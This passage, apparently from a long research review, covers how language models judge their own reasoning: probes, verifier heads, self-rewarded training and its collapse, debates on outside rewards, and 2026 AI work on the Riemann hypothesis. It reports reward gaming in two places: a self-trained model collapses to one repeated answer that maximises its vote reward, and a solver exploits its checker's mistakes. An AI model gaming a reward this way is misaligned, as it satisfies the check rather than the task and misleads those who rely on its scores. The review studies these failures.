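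With four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of math problems, it matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons. On GSM8K it came close to a specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier, about 3,500 times its size. The large verifier was better on harder problems, especially AIME. Results with Llama models show how much room remained when choosing among eight solutions:

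| Generator | Test | Hidden-state verifier | Text verifier | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 40.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 88.3% | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 30.1% | 26.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 56.8% | 52.3% | 87.1% |

In the last row, the larger Llama model wrote at least one correct answer for 87% of the problems, but the verifier picked a correct answer for only 57%.

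Hidden states only make information more usable than text does, because anyone with the model could recompute them from the prompt and the text. In one comparison on GSM8K, a small verifier that read only text had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, while one that read hidden states reached 0.71. The text verifier had to learn language from scratch, whereas the other could use the language processing the generator had already done.

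The best simple scores also did almost as well as the verifier. Li and Zhu tried several, such as choosing the most probable solution or the shortest one, and compared their verifier with whichever did best in each case. The verifier did better in 12 of 16 cases and worse in two, but its average lead was only 0.6 percentage points. This comparison favours the simple scores, because nobody would know in advance which one to use. Still, much of the signal the verifier uses may be close to the model's ordinary confidence.

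When trained on GSM8K or MATH-500 and applied to harder olympiad problems, the verifier still beat the 55-million-parameter text reader at every generator size. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the verifier would transfer to other subjects.

With Qwen3's thinking mode turned on, hidden states from the final write-up were more informative than those from the whole chain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, excluding hidden states from the thinking raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of a chain may reflect a false idea that the model later drops. If so, a state that indicates a problem may be accurate about the current step but predict the final answer poorly.

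### Changing an answer without writing anything

Some models can reason for several steps without producing any text. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and see which answer it would give. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) checked its answer after each of 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions.

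One question asks what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a run as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes, and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracking runs made up 32% of the total and were 34% more accurate than the rest. In 72% of them, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

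The new answer was right in 52% of backtracking runs, which is modest accuracy. The 34% must be a relative difference, which means the other runs were right about 39% of the time. If it were a gap of 34 percentage points, they would have been right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The comparison also can't show that changing the answer caused the improvement, because the questions on which the model backtracks may differ from those it settles immediately.

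Applying the break-even rule for revision requires counting the right answers that the model gave up. The table of abandoned answers lists only the three wrong options, and their shares add up to 100%, so it leaves out any right answers the model abandoned.

On harder questions, where the wrong options were plausible, the model's answers kept changing for 54% more passes than when the wrong options were obviously unrelated to the question. When no option was right, its answers never settled on one. Cui and Ye interpret this pattern as search followed by error correction, in which the model detects that an earlier answer was wrong.

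Continued computation could produce the same pattern without any judgement. Suppose similarity in meaning gives "fish" three points in the first few passes, and slower recall of biology later gives "echinoderm" five. "Echinoderm" overtakes "fish", but nothing has examined "fish" and rejected it. Evidence for an evaluator would have to come from an intervention, which the study did not try. One such intervention would be to disable part of the network and check whether this affects the change of answer but not the first choice.

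### Switching off verification

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did intervene, in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. Their task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, a solution is 40 × 14 / 20. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers in the required format. The trained model wrote out successive attempts and marked each "not 28" or "this works".

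A linear probe predicted the model's upcoming verdict with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state could also change the verdict, so that the model declared success without having found a solution.

Lee's team then looked for the parts of the network that made the comparison. They examined its attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens while the network processes the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number when the model reached a right answer. The team narrowed these to the three that most strongly activated later parts of the network associated with words such as "success".

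The experiment used 300 problems that the model had originally solved. With all 33 heads disabled, or only those three, the model almost always failed to recognise a correct solution and kept trying further combinations. This is direct evidence that an evaluator inside the model determines, without outside help, whether the chain stops or continues.

The three heads are probably not the whole mechanism, because other settings picked out different small groups that also disabled verification when turned off. The 33 heads played a similar role in the model before reinforcement learning, but the group of three was less effective there. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on outside rewards strengthened and concentrated an existing mechanism.

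In a more general 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1, researchers had to disable 351 of 1,920 attention heads to disrupt its checking. Even then, the model usually recovered, first marking a correct solution as wrong and then writing that the numbers did work after all. Its ability to check seems to be spread over many components or to have backups.

Countdown also allows an unusually simple check, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. Most reasoning needs verification based on general knowledge. A proof, for example, has no target number that would show whether a lemma is true. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of verification and expect similar mechanisms in the second, but they did not test for them.

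### Judging a remembered fact

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested a judgement that depends on knowledge. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was right, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

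Among wrong answers, a probe of the hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted whether the model would notice the error with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of behavioural signals. The model computes this state before it sees the request to check. The state was much less informative about whether a changed answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61.

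To test whether the model used the signal, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the states at certain later tokens recovered none of it, although probes could read the verdict there too, so some of the readable signals did not affect the verdict.

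Removing the line-break signal alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. Removing both did more damage in the middle layers than removing only the answer token's signal. A researcher who tried only the first removal could have wrongly concluded that the model ignores the line-break signal.

The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a task about whether one statement follows from another. The signal for detecting errors partly carried over between tasks, but the signal for predicting whether a correction would succeed did not. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the evaluator came from predicting text or from later feedback. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the same signal prompts reasoning models to backtrack, but they tested short factual answers, not long chains.

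### Why steering often fails

If a model has an internal signal for being on the right track, strengthening that signal might improve its reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues tried this in a model with only 3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on written-out searches for solutions to Countdown problems, including explicit steps back from dead ends. A conventional search program produced these examples, so the model learned from outside judgements about where to go next.

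By the end of a search, a probe could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. The researchers then pushed hidden states in the "correct" direction. They found that direction in three ways and applied it in many places. In one of the best results, 5 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. Using the probe's direction at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 answers and made 7 right answers wrong.

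*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and correcting errors on medical questions. Such failures count against steering as a simple way to improve models, but they are weak evidence against an internal evaluator. A model may rely on an internal signal that it is on track, even if changing that signal doesn't supply the next correct step. The Countdown study by Lee's team fits this explanation, because steering changed the model's assessment of its progress without giving it a solution.

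A null result may also mean that the intervention didn't work. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a preliminary check was supposed to switch a model's answer to a chosen alternative. It changed none of 400 answers, so the study drew no conclusion from its steering experiment.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

An internal signal of doubt is useful only if it changes what the model does next. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that the signal does this when the model puts the doubt into words. They say ordinary models usually fail through "silent divergence", in which each step follows smoothly from the last but the chain no longer leads to the right answer. No contradiction appears to prompt a correction. A model that occasionally questions its work even when nothing looks wrong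 has a chance to find the mistake.

GPT-5 checked the responses for chains that went wrong, recovered and reached the right answer. Ordinary models recovered this way in fewer than 1% of 4,800 responses each, almost always after an obvious error. The four reasoning models did so 622 to 755 times each, and 22% to 35% of those recoveries began with doubt alone rather than an obvious error.

On average, only 24% of such doubts came when the chain was actually wrong. Doubts raised at random would be right equally often if chains were wrong 24% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models detect their errors. A misplaced doubt may do no harm beyond using some extra tokens, provided the model rechecks the work and leaves it unchanged.

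In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues cut off failed chains at various points, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, some chains cut off early also recovered, but almost none cut off at 90% of their length did. The phrase didn't say what was wrong, so the model must have been able to find some of its own errors when prompted to check. But Kim and colleagues used the answer key to select failed chains, and they didn't measure how often the same phrase would lead a correct chain to a wrong answer.

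An unwritten doubt can affect later tokens because attention heads read the hidden states of earlier ones, and the line-break experiment shows an unwritten judgement influencing a later verdict. The argument that such a doubt is inert because the model generates each token from the text so far is therefore only partly right. Writing the doubt down does have an advantage, because a judgement that forms in the upper layers can directly affect only the layers above it at later tokens, while a written "I'm not sure" enters at the bottom layer and passes through the whole network.

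They also prove that occasional expressions of doubt will eventually reduce the model's uncertainty to zero. The proof assumes that, while uncertainty is substantial, every such expression reduces it by at least a fixed amount, so it leaves mostly unexplained why expressing doubt reduces uncertainty. The result is also about certainty, and a model can become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

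Training experiments suggest that models can quickly gain or lose the habit of expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues trained several models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 50% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and from 80% to 43% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's drop may be exaggerated, because its score before this training ranged from 50% to 80% depending on the sampling settings.

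By contrast, training on 800 published solutions full of expressions of doubt raised some models' scores on the same test by up to 2.6 times. Other models of similar size and initial accuracy got worse, apparently because they assigned words such as "wait" too low a probability to learn when to use them. The solutions came from R1 and two other reasoning models, so outside rewards had already shaped the expressions of doubt that the newly trained models learned to imitate.

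## Training on self-judged answers compared with outside rewards

A reasoning chain normally has no lasting effect on the model that wrote it. Training can give it one by adjusting the model's weights so that chains like the successful ones become more probable. This requires judging which chains succeeded, which can be done with an answer key, a program test, or the model itself.

### How much a reward can teach

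In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several chains for each problem, and an automatic check gives each chain a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the basic update:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a chain, and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem. The last factor is the change in the model's parameters that would make the chain more probable. If two of eight chains are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right chain gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

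A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Chance of success | Information per reward | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
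| 1% | 0.081 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.8% |

When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a thousand rewards carry about 11 bits in total. Each reward applies to a whole chain, so it doesn't indicate which of several thousand tokens affected the outcome. In mathematics, these are bits of usable information, because the question already determines the answer.

Two other kinds of reward don't require known answers. One gives a chain a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority of the model's attempts. The other rewards confidence, such as the probability the model gave to its own text. Both depend entirely on what the model already produces, so neither can detect an error that the model makes most of the time.

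### Training on majority votes

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on its own majority votes. For each problem, they drew 32 reasoning chains and treated the most common final answer as correct. The model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the three training collections, this peak matched the peak from training on true answers.

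The third collection, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. On these, the model reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training on true answers. Its accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps, whereas the model trained on true answers kept improving. Eventually the self-trained model wrote almost random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the vote is unanimous when every chain ends in the same answer.

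At first, agreement among a model's answers is a fair guide to correctness, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. But when the most common answer is wrong, training on agreement makes the model nearly certain to give that answer.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, using 1% of DAPO.
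- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

Early stopping reintroduces a small outside evaluator. The fixed labels worked about as well as continually updated votes, which suggests that most of the gain came from teaching the model to produce in one attempt the answers already in its original votes.

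### A theorem about self-reward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies these methods more broadly. It calls a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers, and argues that all such rewards lead to sharpening, which shifts probability toward answers the model already favours.

Their main theorem covers majority voting on a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a chain ends in the majority answer. If training carried one update all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

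$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. Under these assumptions, its probability converges geometrically to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ with each update. The final model produces only chains that lead to the original majority answer, in their original proportions. The calculation is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. The rate holds when each update reaches its optimum. Real training takes small steps, so it may converge more slowly.

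### The rise and fall

He et al. tested five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had only been pretrained, on the DAPO dataset. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy on competition problems at first matched or exceeded that from training on true answers. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. The team varied four training settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

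The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, failed gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole chain produced very short answers, and best-of-N selection by probability had the same bias. Two rewards that average the model's certainty over the tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

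The researchers also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is good evidence for the theorem's account of single problems, although the test rewarded confidence rather than a vote.

Training on a small set of problems was much safer. When the team trained for 600 steps on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, runs with 128 or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of a competition, without their answers, raised accuracy on that competition and on a different one. The team therefore recommends intrinsic rewards for adapting a model to a small test set. Shafayat's team had also found no collapse when training on 30 test problems, though the gain over an ordinary vote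 was modest.

He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was almost always wrong. Its accuracy on other problems still rose. Learning the answers to the training problems can't explain the gain, because the model was learning wrong ones. The team's explanation is that sharpening carries over to new problems and helps wherever the model's confidence already matches correctness. They also cite earlier work that attributes the first gains to learning the expected answer format, which a model could also learn from wrong answers.

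The timing of the collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from later training on true answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under self-reward gained more from that training. He et al. say that this test needs no true answers. But they define the collapse as the step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1%, and they calculate reward accuracy by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones.

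### When the model checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues got a better result when models explicitly checked their answers. They used the Countdown number puzzle, with 4,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions and then, under a separate prompt, judged each one right or wrong.

Both models reached higher accuracy than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the solver had begun to exploit the checker's mistakes, but they then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. One version of the smaller model, which already followed instructions well, improved from over 60% to over 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the version with only pretraining worked with just one.

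The paper classes this reward as external, even though the model gives the verdicts, because the reward relies on checking being easier than solving. Arithmetic determines whether an expression equals 28, so the correct verdict stays the same however confident the model becomes. The paper groups this reward with those from compilers and proof checkers, which don't get worse as the model changes.

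However, if an external evaluator is one whose verdict depends on something outside the model, this checker is internal. Although the correct verdict doesn't depend on the model, the checker's actual verdict does, as shown by the drop at step 200, which a compiler would not have had. On this reading, the experiment is evidence that an internal evaluator can sustain training when the check is easy enough. The setup is somewhat unclear because the description also mentions using a program with the true scoring rule "for reward score computation". Elsewhere it calls the model's verdict the reward used in training, so the program probably served only to measure progress.

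### Why training on many problems causes collapse

The theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why a collapsed model gives every problem the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the model using shared parameters across problems.

Suppose every problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model makes three attempts at each. If it answers A with probability $p$, majority-vote training pushes it toward A with an average strength of

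$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push toward answer A is zero when A's probability is 50%, positive above that and negative below, so training makes the more likely answer to each problem even more likely. Suppose A is more likely on half the problems and B on the other half. Their pushes on a shared parameter, such as a general preference for A, cancel out. But if chance shifts that preference slightly toward A, the push toward A strengthens and the push toward B weakens, so the imbalance grows. This continues while the probabilities stay between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the pushes counteract a shared shift.

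The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the shared preference takes over. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and stays undecided for longer, while the shared preference receives a push from all of them. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance. $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence, and $F^*$ is the strongest possible push, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its favoured answers 62% probability, the formula yields about 510 problems, compared with 536 in direct simulation. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the number of problems to about a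 quarter. The formula's result is close to the 512 problems in He's experiment only by coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$ for the simulation.

Ding then trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built to have no shared preference for either answer never collapsed. When Ding added such a preference back, collapse returned, and a strong enough preference made nearly every run collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The numerical predictions were weaker, putting the chance of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than predicting collapse every time.

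Ding tested one proposed remedy, which was to reward the network for balancing its answers between A and B. This stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but its answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Balance doesn't ensure accuracy because many wrong sets of answers are also balanced.

### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves look promising in each position and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to predict that result from the earlier positions and to favour the moves the search preferred.

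AlphaZero used no human games, but it had an outside evaluator because the rules scored every game. Each win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits. The value network, the part of AlphaZero that estimates who will win, learns from those results to judge positions in the middle of a game, so it is an internal evaluator that final scores keep correcting. If the value network had determined the winner instead of the rules, AlphaZero could have scored perfectly by always predicting the same winner, much as the collapsed language model did.

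Self-play also gave AlphaZero a steady supply of suitable problems, because its opponent improved at the same rate. Language models have more trouble generating suitable problems for themselves. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, examine systems in which one model proposes tasks, solves them and judges the solutions. They cite an earlier system whose proposer drifted toward trivial programs that return their input. A checker could score answers to such tasks with perfect accuracy, but the solver would learn almost nothing from them.

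Liu and colleagues measured the "learnable information" in self-made coding tasks using epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can find. The tasks asked for a program's output, for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Program-writing tasks provided the most learnable information, and stronger proposers (the models that create the tasks) produced more of it. As solver size increased, the amount extracted from the tasks rose and then fell, which the team attributes to a shift from learning patterns to memorising.

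Over repeated rounds of self-play, the learnable information fluctuated instead of growing. The solver got worse and the proposed tasks became less varied. The team proposes feeding improvements in the solver back into the proposer and judge, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it look for new outside material. Their experiments diagnose the problem but do not test a complete solution. They also caution that learnable information is not the same as success at a task, because data can contain structure that is irrelevant to the task.

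### Whether outside rewards teach new abilities

Outside rewards avoid the collapse that occurs when a model rewards itself for agreeing with its own answers, but they may still only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

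The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that base models assigned a reasonable probability to the chains the trained models wrote. They conclude that the training made models find correct chains more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Learning from a stronger model's chains, however, could widen that range.

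A base model can score lower than a trained model with one attempt per problem but higher with many. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 80% however many attempts it gets, while the base model scores 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. The base model is therefore better for someone who can check all 256 answers, but without a checker, its few correct answers can't be picked out from the wrong ones. Pass@k assumes a perfect evaluator at the end, whereas training with outside rewards uses past verdicts to improve the model so that it needs less help later.

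One reply is that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. In work on how outside rewards affect correct reasoning, cited in *G3PO* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue's team had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On problems from a harder competition, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but they show that luck can't explain all of the base models' successes after many attempts. Guessing is also unlikely to explain similar results in programming, where a solution had to pass a set of tests.

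### Longer training and lost solutions

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested models that had not trained for long enough. ProRL, a project that extended the training, reported that models learned to solve problems the base model failed even after many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, during ordinary training, some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

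The losses occur partly because training samples attempts in small groups. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so training rarely reinforces the rare solution. Updates from other problems may make it rarer still. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should protect these rare successes because repeated attempts and search are most useful in such cases.

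The largest recent comparison supports a modest version of Yue's conclusion. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, that had trained with outside rewards after already learning to write long chains. Yang divided each model's gain into three parts:

- Finishing, or giving an answer before reaching the token limit
- Reliability, or being right more often among finished answers
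- Reach, or solving problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the reverse

On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four test sets. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions. The starting models had already learned from the chains of stronger models, so these results are weaker evidence about training that begins with a model that has only been pretrained.

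### More than sharpening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether training with outside rewards only strengthens the base model's preferences. If so, sharpening the base model's probabilities should have the same effect. Training with outside rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities by favouring chains that the base model finds probable, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

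The researchers then let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Much of the gain came from the first word, since accuracy reached 13.2% when the base model was only made to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did. Starting the same way and then using the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed gave 14.7%. The rest of the gain therefore depended on choices that the base model did not prefer.

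This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The base model could carry out nearly all of the reasoning, so it already had most of the ability. But at a few points it needed the trained model's decisions, which it could not get from its own confidence. A self-reward would have reinforced the base model's preferences at those points. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that outside rewards changed a model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

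### Learning to combine skills

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual operations on strings of text. Through training with outside rewards, the model then learned to apply one operation to the result of another, a combination it had not seen. The skill extended to longer combinations and to a different task whose individual operations the model already knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

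In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) followed such learning step by step. They pretrained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

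The trained model had learned to merge steps. It could turn "bae" directly into "a", although pretraining had shown it only the two separate replacements. These shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on new problems. However, the hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit in 256 tokens, so part of what the model learned was a shorter way to write something it could already do. This resembles Yang's finishing gains.

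The failed attempts were useful too. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and a false shortcut appears in one success and three failures. A method that imitates only the successful chains will copy the shortcut. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes the shortcut less likely. In the experiment, imitation improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then levelled off and left it with many more false shortcuts.

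Other studies found that combining skills is much harder to learn when no attempt succeeds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string operations in a row. Models trained directly with outside rewards stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first trained on worked combinations reached about 40%, and outside rewards then raised it to about 50% with half the training data or less. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had already seen some combinations, and says its results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

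Models also seem limited in how new a strategy they can learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematical tests, models trained on separate skills usually failed on problems that required combining them, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that called for a different kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects and could combine what they had learned, but their scores also stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

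### The dispute in late 2026

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of outside rewards depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes three cases:

| What the base model can do | What outside rewards are likely to achieve |
|---|---|
| It sometimes writes complete solutions | They make those solutions frequent, with large gains for one attempt and small gains for many |
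| It has the separate skills but rarely combines them | They can teach the combination if some attempts succeed |
| It lacks some of the skills | They achieve little until other training supplies the skills |

This explains most of the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mainly tested problems that base models sometimes solved, while Yuan's team studied skills that a model had but did not combine. This explanation doesn't fully account for why some models learned to combine skills without any examples and others did not. One possible reason is that some models were more likely to succeed by accident, and a reward can act only on chains that the model writes.

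Qu's experiments on three small models support this explanation. Some models could reliably perform each skill separately but still failed to improve, because none of their training attempts solved a whole problem. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the skills, the models began to succeed occasionally, and outside rewards then produced substantial gains.

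## What AI work on open research problems shows

The training studies used problems whose answers somebody already knew. An open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have learned one from its training data. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. These cases show what long reasoning can achieve, but they help settle the dispute about evaluators only when it is clear what evaluated the work in progress.

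### Checks during a search and checks after it

A check can confirm a solution without helping to find it. Suppose a solver factors 8,051 by trial division, and a colleague then multiplies 83 by 97 to check the result. The multiplication confirms the answer, but the solver would have found the same factors without it. If the colleague had instead commented on each idea as the solver tried it, the colleague would have been part of the search.

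All the famous proofs of 2026 described here come with certificates from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A certificate shows that the proof is correct, but not whether Lean, the model or a person rejected the earlier bad ideas. A model can also use Lean during the search by writing its argument in Lean as it goes, which produces an error message whenever a step fails.

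### A search with a partly published record

One of the better-documented searches produced a more modest result than the famous proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many prime numbers there are below a given size. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

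According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session it coordinated about 60 helper agents, ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and downloaded 54 research papers. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

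Claude's reasoning drew on outside knowledge from the papers, and programs can check ideas independently of its judgement. A program that tests a conjectured inequality at a thousand points can refute it in seconds, although it can't prove it. These totals don't show how many of the 650 rejected ideas were refuted by a calculation and how many Claude abandoned on its own judgement. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, but an explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence than a transcript.

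Sumner supplied a target and encouragement but no mathematics, so the direction of the search came from the model and the earlier literature. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, reviewed the finished proof. The company also sent it to two outside experts, and Claude wrote a version in Lean.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic did not expect those techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it using a different approach, and Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they worked.

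The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at a point. For example, $x^2$ has multiplicity two at zero because its derivative, $2x$, is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a derivative, so the argument was hard to adapt to them.

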